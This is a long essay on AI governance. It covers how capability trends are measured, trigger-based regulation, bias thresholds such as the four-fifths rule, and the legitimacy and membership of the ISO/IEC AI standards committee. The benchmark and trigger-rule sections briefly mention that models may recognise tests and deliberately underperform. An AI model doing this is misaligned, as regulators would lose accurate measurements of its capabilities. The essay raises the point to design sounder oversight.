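The best-known trend line for AI agents comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has models attempt a set of mostly software tasks and assigns each task a length based on how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same year. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons for recent models by up to 20%.

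The measured rate of growth depends heavily on the start date. In the January data the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Starting from 320 minutes, a year of growth at the slowest rate would bring the horizon to about 19 hours, or half a working week, while the fastest rate would bring it to about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks. A labour ministry deciding when to expect pressure on junior programming jobs would plan quite differently for each.

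By May 2026 METR had put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The trend may have continued, sped up or slowed down since then, but those tasks can no longer show which. Even a reliable figure would need careful interpretation, because success half the time is far too low for paying benefits or prescribing medicine, and software tasks are easier to score than most office work.

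Other tests have similar problems. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that top scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once the best models all score close to 100%, a test cannot show which of them is more capable. Models may also have memorised the answers during training, and some can recognise that they are being tested and underperform. Governments also mostly see the safety data that developers choose to share.

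### Short and long timelines

Forecasters still disagree widely about dates. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

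The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicts later dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In the institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

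Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute defines general intelligence as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much more demanding standard than building the next model. Clark's company also sells AI, which gives him an interest in expectations of rapid progress, though that does not make him wrong. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

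At a June 2024 meeting of the OECD's expert group, some members wanted governments to prepare for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or sooner (OECD, 2024). Others doubted that the concept was coherent, and one said large technology companies often promoted the subject to attract funding. Governments have no good way to settle this dispute, but they can prefer measures that would be worth having in either case. Training officials to test AI systems, for instance, is useful whether the most powerful systems arrive in three years or twenty-five.

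Even if governments could predict when AI will reach a given capability, they would still be uncertain about its social effects. The United Nations panel cites evidence that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel attributes this contrast to differences between the countries' institutions. A Brazilian finance minister who knew exactly what models could do in 2030 would still have to work out whether Brazil's labour market was more likely to follow the American or the Danish pattern.

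### Acting before the evidence is complete

The United Nations General Assembly created the panel in 2025 with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence for a decision may arrive too late to use. This is the Collingridge dilemma on a shorter timescale, because people have adopted AI so fast. The panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

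Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which a separate international group of experts reviewed the science. According to the report, rules that come too early may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew a firmer conclusion at the launch of the panel's report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was his own advice, since the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. It is good advice for measures that produce evidence, such as a duty to report serious incidents or a right for outside experts to test models, because these cost relatively little and improve later decisions. It is harder to defend for a detailed rule about a capability that no model has yet shown,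 because the drafters would be guessing at both the danger and the remedy.

### Deciding the response in advance

Governments can avoid some of the guesswork about AI progress by agreeing now on what they will do if a particular capability or incident appears, whenever that happens. They will then have a response ready even if progress is fast, and an agreement that goes unused because progress is slow will require little beyond testing.

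Suppose a regulator worries about models that can break into a small company's network without human help. The regulator writes a rule with a trigger, a measurement and a response. Before a model is released, an independent laboratory has it try 20 times to break into simulated networks that neither the model nor its developer has seen. If it succeeds at least 10 times, which is the trigger, the developer may supply it only to vetted security firms for the next 30 days, while the laboratory runs a longer test. If the longer test clears the model, the restriction ends automatically. Otherwise, the restriction stays until the developer shows that its safeguards block this kind of use.

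A model will sometimes trigger the rule by luck. Suppose the regulator would tolerate a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts over the long run but considers one that succeeds in 60% dangerous. If the attempts are independent, the tolerable model has a 4.8% chance of reaching 10 successes in 20, and the dangerous one has about a 13% chance of falling short. If the laboratory tests 50 models in a year, five of them dangerous and 45 tolerable, it will on average catch about four of the dangerous models and raise about two false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three will be false.

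A false alarm in this scheme restricts a developer's sales for 30 days. That is probably acceptable if an unrestricted release could lead to thousands of break-ins. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify, so a rule with a crude test needs a mild and reversible response. The regulator can also pay for a better test. With 60 attempts and a trigger of 27 successes, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1% for each tolerable model, and the chance of missing a dangerous model falls slightly below that.

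Extra attempts reduce only errors due to chance. They do not help if a model detects the test and performs below its ability, or if the laboratory gives it worse tools than a criminal would. The regulator should therefore also impose the 30-day restriction after a confirmed break-in by a released model. Companies would have to report break-ins, because a regulator that relied on the news would have the same gaps as AIM. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

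Some existing rules use a simpler trigger, the amount of computing power used to train a model. This is convenient because a regulator can calculate it before anyone runs the model. But computing power measures danger only indirectly, so an efficient model could fall below the threshold and still be able to break into networks. The OECD's expert group also heard that outside critics consider the present thresholds arbitrary.

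Leading developers already restrict models that cross risk thresholds, but the United Nations panel points out that they set the thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. A company can therefore raise a threshold when its next model comes close to it. A public rule, with testing by an independent laboratory, is harder to change quietly, although a government could still amend it under pressure from industry.

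Rules of this kind still require foresight, because somebody has to decide which capabilities to test. The regulator in the example thought of network break-ins. If the first serious harm came from agents that manipulate elderly customers into moving their savings, its laboratory would have been running the wrong test. The expert group's list of 38 risks is useful because a regulator can work out what it would measure and do about each one.

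## Why does it matter who sets the standards?

A committee that decides how to test an AI system often also decides what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. Engineers can measure how differently a system treats two groups, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how large a difference is fair. People affected by these decisions therefore have reason to ask who makes them.

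### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, shows how a measurement can contain a value judgment. It compares the rates at which a selection procedure accepts members of different groups. If a protected group's rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate, the procedure may be discriminatory. EEOC's *Select Issues*, guidance on hiring algorithms from the US agency that handles workplace discrimination, notes that many employers already monitor their traditional procedures for disproportionately negative effects on grounds such as race or sex.

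Suppose an AI system screens job applications and invites 50% of the men and 38% of the women to an interview. Dividing 38 by 50 gives 0.76, so the rule flags the system. If it had invited three more of every 100 women, or 41%, the ratio would be 0.82 and the system would pass.

No calculation can show that the limit should be 80%. A limit of 90% would flag both systems, and a limit of 70% would flag neither. A stricter limit means more investigations of employers, including some who have done nothing wrong, while a looser one leaves more unfair systems in use. Whoever sets the limit decides how to divide these burdens between employers and applicants.

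The rule also ignores how many people applied. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 50% and 38% fail the rule, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the system favoured neither sex. With 1,000 of each, rates of 50% and 41% pass, even though they are much stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

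Even the choice to count acceptances can be disputed. A system that accepts 95% of men and 80% of women has an acceptance ratio of 0.84 and passes. But it rejects 5% of men and 20% of women, so a woman is four times as likely to be rejected. An employer choosing whom to interview might reasonably count acceptances. If the system decided who keeps a disability benefit, claimants would probably want the committee to count rejections.

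Countries also differ on what an employer may do about a gap. One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi said that deploying a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK because of its equality laws. Roberts and Ziosi cite no legal source for this, and the claim is too broad. The rule only sets a threshold for closer scrutiny, and the Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, does not forbid employers from comparing selection rates.

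The legal risk comes from acting on the result. Suppose a standard told employers to raise women's scores until 40% of them got an interview. British law permits only a very limited form of positive discrimination, according to UK Labour Law Blog's *The Limits of Positive Action under the Equality Act 2010* (2025). The government's guidance, *Positive action in the workplace*, explains that an employer may favour a candidate from an under-represented group when choosing between equally qualified people. This exception does not cover a blanket policy of favouring that group, according to two law firms' publications, DavidsonMorris' *Positive Action vs Positive Discrimination* and BCLP's *Affirmative action in the US*. An automatic increase in women's scores would probably be unlawful for the same reason.

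The system that invites 41% of women could also pass the American test and still break British law, which sets no safe ratio. In Britain, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The interviewee was right that the American rule does not transfer neatly, but a British employer could use it as a prompt to investigate.

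### Bias as inaccuracy

ISO and IEC took a different approach in ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the report treats bias as a kind of accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness. Technical reports provide information and set no requirements, but their concepts may shape later standards.

Defining bias as inaccuracy can change whether a system counts as biased, even though the definition looks neutral. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company whose records, based on managers' ratings, class 50 of the men and 38 of the women as suitable. A model that reproduces these records perfectly makes no errors for either sex, so it has no bias when bias is measured by accuracy. But the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. To pass, the model would have to invite two women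 whom the records class as unsuitable, which would lower its accuracy for women to 98%.

Whether those two invitations correct an injustice or create one depends on the records. If managers demanded better work from women before giving them the same rating, the model has learned the managers' prejudice, and checking its accuracy against the same records will never reveal this. Better records would settle that point. But if the ratings were sound and fewer women were suitable because the company had trained fewer of them, no data could settle whether an employer may let past unequal treatment count against applicants, and the committee would have to decide.

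Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees disagreed about whether standards bodies should handle social questions such as fairness. One pointed out that the bodies had developed around devices for which engineers could specify a measurement and a safe result, and had little experience of social questions. Some doubted that an international standard could deal with fairness, because countries have different values and laws. Others thought that committees could give more abstract technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

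A standards committee might define several measures of bias, explain when they conflict, and require each developer to publish its choice with reasons. This would usefully expose a decision that a single measure of accuracy hides, but it would leave that decision to the developer, who has a financial interest in it. If the committee set the limit on bias itself, it would be making social policy. A reasonable compromise is for the committee to define the measures and a legislature or regulator to set the limit, although this only works in countries where one of them is willing to act.

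### The right to make rules

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and to reward compliance or penalize noncompliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that the standards bodies have a generally strong reputation with governments and industry. That is evidence of sociological legitimacy among those two groups, but it does not show whether a rejected job applicant has any reason to accept a committee's idea of fairness.

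If an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to follow its rules even when they would have written them differently. A hospital in Ghana might use an international form for reporting AI errors, although it prefers its own, because it accepts the process that produced the form. Some rules hardly need this acceptance. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the rule about which side of the road to drive on. People care that there is a rule but have little reason to argue about which one. A standard on bias needs more acceptance of the process because people disagree on moral grounds about what the standard should say.

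The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake. Rules that interfere with life, liberty or property, or that violate people's deeply held beliefs, need stronger arguments than rules that make everyone slightly better off. On this view, a standard that helps decide who gets a job or a medical diagnosis needs much more justification than a standard for naming data files, which needs little more than competent drafting.

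Scharpf described two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, meaning that the process responds to what they want. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, meaning that the rules solve their problems. A hiring standard would have input legitimacy if applicants and employers had influenced it, and output legitimacy if it reduced discrimination at a tolerable cost. Scharpf thought that, in national democracies, neither kind could fully make up for a lack of the other.

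Standards bodies base their claim to input legitimacy largely on consensus. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) described consensus and majority rule as two ways to govern people whose interests conflict, but by consensus he meant the widest possible agreement among the people and groups affected. ISO, by contrast, looks for general agreement among those who take part. If software vendors and employers agree on a hiring standard without any applicants present, they have reached consensus in ISO's sense but not in Scharpf's.

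In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, the quality of what happens between input and output. She judged it by whether the process is efficient, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation, and whether it holds decision-makers accountable. Good input can sometimes compensate for weak output, or the reverse, but Schmidt doubted that the public would overlook bad policy or minimal participation because the process was good. But an incompetent, corrupt or biased process discredits both input and output.

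ISO's requirement that committees respond to every comment improves throughput, meaning the quality of the standard-setting process. If Schmidt is right, following this rule earns a committee little credit with the public when few outsiders commented, but ignoring an objection from a disability group could cast doubt on an otherwise sound standard.

### Criteria for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane rejected three simple tests of whether an international institution is legitimate. The first is the consent of states, which fails because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The second is the consent of democratic states, which is better, but voters are far removed from international officials, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. The third is global democracy, which the world lacks the institutions and shared public life to support.

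Under the more complicated standard they proposed, democracies that respect their citizens' rights should normally continue to consent to the institution, and the institution should meet three further criteria. It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and must not stubbornly remain much worse than a feasible alternative. It must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them.

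An AI standards body could fail any of these criteria. It would fail on human rights if it kept endorsing a technique that it knew governments were using to find and imprison dissidents. It would fail on benefit if it blocked the adoption of much better tests that another organisation had ready. It would fail on integrity, the criterion most directly related to participation, if it advertised worldwide consensus but let a few delegations write the text. A small club of companies that presents itself as one would not fail in this way, because it has made no such promise to anyone else.

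Buchanan and Keohane also required openness, because outsiders usually cannot see enough of an institution to judge it. They compared an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who refuses to let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can reasonably assume the worst. A standards body must explain its important decisions publicly, and independent groups must be able to check the explanation and challenge the terms on which the body is accountable. The World Bank, for instance, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

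AI standards bodies fall short by this measure. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on how the bodies make standards, and the public cannot find out who proposed or drafted a given standard at many of them. But the criteria require less than campaigners for wide participation often do. Buchanan and Keohane said that, for now, an institution can be legitimate even if many of the people it affects take no part in evaluating its goals and policies, so the case for including those people in standard-setting needs further arguments.

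### Who is affected?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but saw that it had awkward consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

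The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts such consequences. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he argues that people originally had good reason to share a government with their neighbours, because they dealt with them more often, more deeply, more predictably and on a wider range of matters than with anyone else. Distance was a rough guide to these dealings, and it has become a poor one. Goodin thinks that people who are regularly and strongly affected by others far away should have a vote, at least on the matters that affect them.

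A developer in California may train a model that an employer in Manila uses to reject an applicant from Cebu. The applicant lives near neither of them, but the choice of bias test affects her more than it affects most Californians.

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, holds that only people bound by a rule should have a say in it. A voluntary standard binds nobody by itself, so on this view the applicant in Cebu has no claim until a law adopts the standard, and even then the law may bind only the employer. This seems too narrow for standards about harm, since the people harmed seldom have duties under the rule.

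The all-affected principle has the opposite weakness. A general standard on language models could affect several billion people, and no committee can seat them all. The principle also leaves open how much influence each person should have. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare several ways of weighting votes. One makes a person's vote on each decision proportional to her stake in it. Another gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. Either could give the applicant more influence over a hiring standard than over one on medical images, but a standards body would struggle to calculate the weights.

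Fung and Gray describe less demanding versions of the principle, in which influence can mean speaking at a meeting, having a union negotiate on one's behalf, or being entitled to a review of how a decision will affect one's interests. The principle can also help identify problems. If a standard seriously harms a group that had no way to object, someone should investigate, whatever theory of democracy explains what went wrong. A standards body could apply the principle this way now by listing the groups a proposal would affect and checking which have no way to take part in the work.

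Wide participation does not give a committee authority over everything. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) argues that even an ideal democracy, with no limit on who may vote, should have some limits on what it decides. A committee with members from every country could still be the wrong body to decide, for example, whether employers may discriminate by religion.

### Fairness

Calls for wider participation tend to conflate four reasons for it: fairness, knowledge, adoption and protection against capture. These reasons rest on different premises and often support including different participants.

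The argument from fairness starts from the premise that anyone who bears serious burdens under a rule is owed some influence over it. AI standards can impose such burdens, and some of the people who bear them have no influence over the standards, so the present arrangement wrongs them.

The first premise is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on the standard. It is doubtful for a standard that few companies follow and much more plausible for one that a law or a large buyer enforces. To support it, researchers would have to show that a standard changed how systems treat people, for instance by comparing rejection rates for job applicants before and after employers adopted it.

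The second premise is moral, so evidence alone cannot prove it. A critic could say that people are owed a fair outcome but not a part in producing it. The usual reply is that respecting people as reasoning adults includes letting them argue about rules that seriously affect them. This reply is persuasive when the rule rests on a contested value, such as the choice of a bias threshold, but less so when the choice is purely technical and an applicant would have little to argue about. If the argument succeeds, it holds even when the applicants' participation does not improve the text.

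### Knowledge

By contrast, the argument from knowledge holds only if participation improves the text of the standards. Its premises are that good standards require facts about how systems fail in use, that some of these facts are known only to the people who use the systems or are subject to them, and that participation is a good way to bring these facts to a committee that will act on them.

A nurse in western Kenya may know that a dictation system drops words when patients switch between Swahili, English and Luo mid-sentence. An engineer in Munich who tests each language separately would miss this. Roberts and Ziosi note that bias differs between languages and that some models carry over patterns from a majority language to others, often with unintended results.

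The last premise is the weak point. The nurse could report the fault in an interview or a field study without joining a committee, and she might prefer to. Joining the committee is better when its members do not know what to ask, or when someone must keep explaining the problem as the draft changes. Researchers could test this by giving the same task to two drafting groups, only one of which includes people who have used the system, and checking whether that group's standard detects more real failures. A simpler study could trace which comments changed a draft and who made them.

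### Adoption

Supporters also argue that people are more willing to follow rules they helped to write. AI standards need willing users, so wider participation in writing them should increase their use. Buchanan and Keohane offer some support for this argument, since they expect backing based on moral reasons to last longer than backing based on self-interest alone.

But the argument favours the developers, employers and regulators who must put a standard into practice, not job applicants. An African regulator who helped to write a test might well be more willing to require it, which is a good reason to include her. The same reasoning could count against including an applicants' group if its demands made companies less willing to adopt the test. Using the argument to support seats for the public requires evidence that public confidence leads companies or governments to act.

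A country that already intends to adopt a standard has more reason to send experts, so a difference in adoption between countries that took part and countries that did not would be hard to interpret. Travel grants could allow a fairer test. If more national bodies applied than a fund could support, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare adoption between those that received grants and those that did not.

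### Protection against capture

Capture occurs when a group with a strong private interest shapes a rule to its own advantage. The cost of attending meetings is small for a company that stands to gain millions from a favourable test, while each person harmed by the test may lose only a little. If nobody objects, the company's experts can write the test to suit their own product. The argument for including participants with different interests is that they will notice and resist.

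The independence of participants matters more than their number. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large companies place experts on several national committees at once. A committee could therefore add ten countries whose experts work for the same few companies. Newcomers may also depend on insiders to explain the procedure, which gives the insiders more influence.

Evidence of capture would require records of who employs and pays each participant, which amendments they proposed and which the committee accepted. An investigator could then check whether the final text favours particular companies, and whether it does so less often when independent experts take part. The text may favour a company because its engineers had the best proposal, so the investigator would also need a technical judgment from someone outside the industry.

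### Resembling people and acting for them

A committee can include only a few members of any large group, so someone has to represent the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes four views of representation distinguished by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. The formal view concerns how a representative gets her position and how she is held accountable for what she does in it. The descriptive view concerns how much she resembles the people she represents, the symbolic view concerns what she means to them, and the substantive view concerns what she does for them.

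A committee member can easily resemble a group without acting for it, or the reverse. Suppose a Nigerian engineer who works for an American cloud company joins a committee on hiring software. She resembles Nigerian applicants in nationality and perhaps in experience, but her employer sells the software and pays for her time. A Swedish union lawyer might have no obvious resemblance to the applicants and still argue for their interests at every meeting. Resemblance has some value, especially for the argument from knowledge, since the engineer may know about Nigerian schools and job titles that the software misinterprets. But counting members' nationalities does not show whether anyone acted for the applicants.

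*Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, explains the substantive view in more detail. On this view, representatives act in people's interest and respond to their wishes, and should be neither independent experts nor mere messengers. ISO's working groups do not fit this description, because their members are experts acting in a personal capacity. This does no harm if the drafts contain only technical choices, but if they contain choices about fairness, nobody in the group has a duty to act for the people concerned. Representation begins only when the national bodies comment and vote, and by then the main choices may be hard to reopen.

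Authorisation and accountability offer a partial remedy. A patients' association could choose its own delegate, instruct her on the issues it cares about, ask for reports and replace her if she ignored its members. She would still need freedom to negotiate, since a delegate who may only repeat instructions cannot agree to a compromise.

### Is expertise enough?

Some scholars believe that technical rule-making needs protection from politics more than it needs participation. Scharpf discusses a version of this view by Giandomenico Majone, who saw the EU mainly as a regulator that makes markets more efficient. On this view, a regulation that increases general welfare without damaging anyone's significant interests needs no democratic approval, and political interference would only make it worse.

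The conclusion follows if the premise is true, and it probably is for part of the work on AI standards. For example, how to calculate a margin of error doesn't need a public debate. Scharpf replied that regulation usually creates losers as well as winners. When the EU opened state monopolies to competition, consumers may have benefited, but hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs. The four-fifths rule also creates losers wherever the committee sets the threshold.

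Expertise is a good reason to let specialists design a test, but a poor reason to let them choose its purpose. Central banks and regulators make important decisions without standing for election, but in Scharpf's account of independent agencies, a legislature normally sets their goals and can overrule them or end their independence. An international standards committee has no legislature above it. A national parliament can refuse to use the committee's standard but cannot amend it.

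### Do voluntary standards need a democratic licence?

A standards body can reasonably argue that it does not need the public's permission to write a standard that is truly optional, just as a chess club does not need it to write its own rules. That argument fails once a law, a contract or a trade rule gives the standard force. The EU's highest court, for example, has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

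States must also be able to refuse in practice. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak country can hardly choose to stay out of the WTO, because doing so would harm it too much, so its consent does little to make the rules legitimate. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, considers the related problem of states having equal votes but unequal stakes. He sees an advantage in arrangements that leave states morally free to decide whether to enter an agreement. Uruguay has this freedom if it can decline an AI standard without much harm, but has much less if its software companies would lose their European customers.

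This freedom also belongs to governments and companies. The applicant in Cebu cannot opt out of the standard the employer's software follows, and she may not know it exists.

### Do state delegates speak for their people?

National votes represent people poorly if their government does not answer to them, so including more countries in standard-setting would not necessarily give more people a say. For example, when a committee votes on a standard for recognising faces in crowds, a delegation from a country that imprisons protesters may vote for a version that suits the police, and the protesters will appear in the record as citizens of a country in favour.

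Buchanan and Keohane warn that relying on the consent of democratic governments alone could harm the world's poorest people, because these governments answer to their own voters and are generally richer than others. Excluding repressive governments from the vote also does nothing for the people they repress. Buchanan and Keohane rely instead on independent organisations that gather information, criticise institutions and make themselves heard across borders. A human rights group in exile, for example, could oppose the standard on crowds even though its government supports it. To do this effectively, the group must be able to read the draft while there is still time to change it. Even then, it could only argue its case, because the government would keep the vote.

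### A seat only for show

Inclusion can make matters worse when it is only for show. A company or committee can point to a disability group's presence as evidence of support, even if the group lost every argument. The AI Standards Hub in Britain and NIST in the United States have run pilot schemes that collect comments on drafts from a broader range of people and forward the comments to the committees. Some of the civil society representatives whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were sceptical, saying that nothing short of full participation would secure meaningful influence.

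Commenting on a draft standard can be worthwhile, because a well-argued comment can change the text and full participation takes more time than many groups have. But it is reasonable to be suspicious of a consultation until the committee shows what the comments changed. A group that is invited to take part can ask whether it will see the draft before the main choices are made, whether anyone will pay for its time, and whether the committee will publish any dissent from the group. If the answers are poor, the group may do better to refuse and criticise the standard from outside. Buchanan and Keohane's account depends on critics whose interests do not coincide too closely with the institution's, and a group that has spent three years negotiating a text may find it harder to criticise.

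## Who writes AI standards today, and who has influence?

Any national standards body that belongs to ISO or IEC can join the international committee on AI, and 75 countries had done so by September 2025. But the people who propose projects, draft the text and run the meetings come from far fewer countries. Large technology companies can also pay for much more of this work than trade unions or small firms can.

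### The members of SC 42

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, had 49 participating and 26 observing members, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). An early SC 42 presentation listed 22 participating members, and by December 2020 ISO listed 31, along with 16 observers. The subcommittee now has slightly more participating members than its parent committee, JTC 1, which had 47 in November 2025, according to JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025).

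Membership growth over the latest year is less certain. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 puts it at about 15%, but its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 40 participating members on one page and 45 on the next. With 25 observers, the 2024 total was either 65 or 70, so growth was either 7% or 15%. Roberts and Ziosi also use the figure of 45 participating members.

The two business plans report that developing countries make up about a third of the members, which would be about 25 countries in 2025. They do not break the membership down by continent or show how many of the developing countries participate and how many only observe. The difference matters because an observer can follow the work for years without sending anyone to help write a draft.

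More than four-fifths of the world's people live in developing countries. These countries are also a majority of states, so the gap would remain even if the comparison counted each country once.

### Chairs, convenors and editors

A committee's officers prepare its agendas, run its meetings and judge whether its members agree. The same American has chaired SC 42 since its creation, and his term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The American national body also provides the secretariat.

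The 2025 plan lists 19 officer posts, including the convenors who lead the working groups. The United States and Ireland have four each, Japan has three and the United Kingdom has two. Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each. European countries hold nearly half the posts, although Europe has less than a tenth of the world's population. Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East have none. Africa's only post is held by a South African who co-leads the group on natural language processing on behalf of a partner committee.

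The information on editors, who turn a working group's decisions into text, is older. A committee history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects in October 2020. British editors had four of these projects, German and French editors two each, and editors from China, India and Japan one each. The technical report that treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy had a British editor.

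| Measure | Developing countries' share |
|---|---|
| World population | Over 80% |
| SC 42 members, September 2025 | About 33% |
| Editorships renewed in October 2020 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Officers' posts, September 2025 | 2 of 19 (11%) |

These figures count China as a developing country. Without China, developing countries would still have about two-thirds of the world's population but only one of the 19 posts. With China included, they held two posts in both 2024 and 2025, while the list grew from 15 to 19.

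Posts are an imperfect measure of influence, because a chair is supposed to set national interests aside and a convenor cannot publish a text that the members reject. Ireland's four posts suggest that a small country can gain a prominent role if its experts volunteer. But volunteers need an employer or a government to pay for their time, which is easier to arrange in Ireland than in Bangladesh.

Travel adds to the cost. Of the first nine full meetings that members could attend in person, four were in Europe, four in Asia and one in California. About half of the roughly 250 attendees now join online. They save the airfare but miss the conversations over coffee in which people often settle disputed paragraphs.

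### Organisations without a vote

Some outside organisations take part as liaisons, which can see drafts and contribute but cannot vote. ISO lists 28 for SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Small Business Standards, a European association that represents small firms.

At least ten of the 28 organisations on the list are European, and none is a regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America. A French trade union can therefore reach the committee through its European confederation as well as its national body. A Filipino union has no regional confederation on the list, so it depends much more on whether its national body will listen. UNESCO and the UN's industrial development agency are also on the list, but they answer to governments.

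SC 42 named consumers and wider society as groups it should engage more, but its 2025 plan lists this among the challenges it has "successfully resolved". As evidence, the committee cites a project that the OECD proposed, an initial work plan with the World Economic Forum, and an increase in the number of member countries. The OECD represents governments and the Forum is best known for its work with large companies, so neither is a substitute for a consumer group. SC 42 concedes elsewhere in the plan that widening participation may remain a challenge.

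Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, acknowledges more openly that it still wants more participation from developing countries, consumer representatives and governments. It hopes that virtual meetings will help.

### What participants report

Membership lists cannot show who speaks in meetings or whose proposals succeed. The best evidence on this comes from the 50 interviews by Roberts and Ziosi. Because people who write standards have an interest in promoting them, Roberts and Ziosi deliberately interviewed a mix of people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people who work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in government or business. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail", meaning a problem for ISO to solve.

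Roberts and Ziosi used a larger sample than usual because such varied interviewees took longer to start repeating one another. Their interviews can reveal different kinds of problem, but not how common each one is. If ten of the 50 interviewees had complained about a company, it would not follow that a fifth of all standards experts would. The study asked whether standards bodies were suited to dealing with bias in language models, and did not set out to measure participation.

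One interviewee described AI standards as the most diverse standards work they had ever taken part in. However, the interviews showed that civil society organisations, small and medium-sized firms, and participants from the Global South were underrepresented. The main obstacles were money and time. Global North countries sent much larger delegations and spoke more, while Global South countries often abstained from votes.

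In *Navigating the Revolution*, Dewan, Kashyap and Meyers (2025) describe a similar pattern in international AI governance forums. Richer countries are far more engaged, and some affected communities have no meaningful voice even when their country has a seat. An Indian delegation, for example, might consist entirely of software exporters, with nobody to speak for the workers who label training data.

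Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards cannot be fair and representative without the three missing groups. They are right about "representative", almost by definition. "Fair" is harder to establish, because a narrow committee could still write a rule that treats absent people well. Its members would be more likely to overlook harms they had never experienced, but someone would have to examine the text to know whether they had overlooked any.

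### The advantage of time

One interviewee said the greatest inequality is between experts whom large technology companies pay to work on standards 80 hours a week and civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Eighty hours is probably an exaggeration for any one person, but even a 40-hour week would be eight times as much.

SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. Someone with five hours a week to follow them all would have about five minutes for each. A disability organisation has to choose one or two projects and hope that the others do not affect its members. A company with several full-time experts can follow a dozen, notice when a definition in one draft will change the meaning of another, and prepare an amendment before each meeting. SC 42 tries to keep its groups' meetings from overlapping, which helps small delegations, but delegates still need time to read the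 drafts.

Experience adds to the advantage. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A project normally has at most 36 months to reach its final vote, so even someone who joins on the first day could spend half of that time learning how to take part, while the group makes its main choices. Interviewees also said experienced participants can easily sideline people who do not know the procedures. For instance, a newcomer may raise a serious objection at the final vote, when it is too late to change the technical content.

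### The first draft

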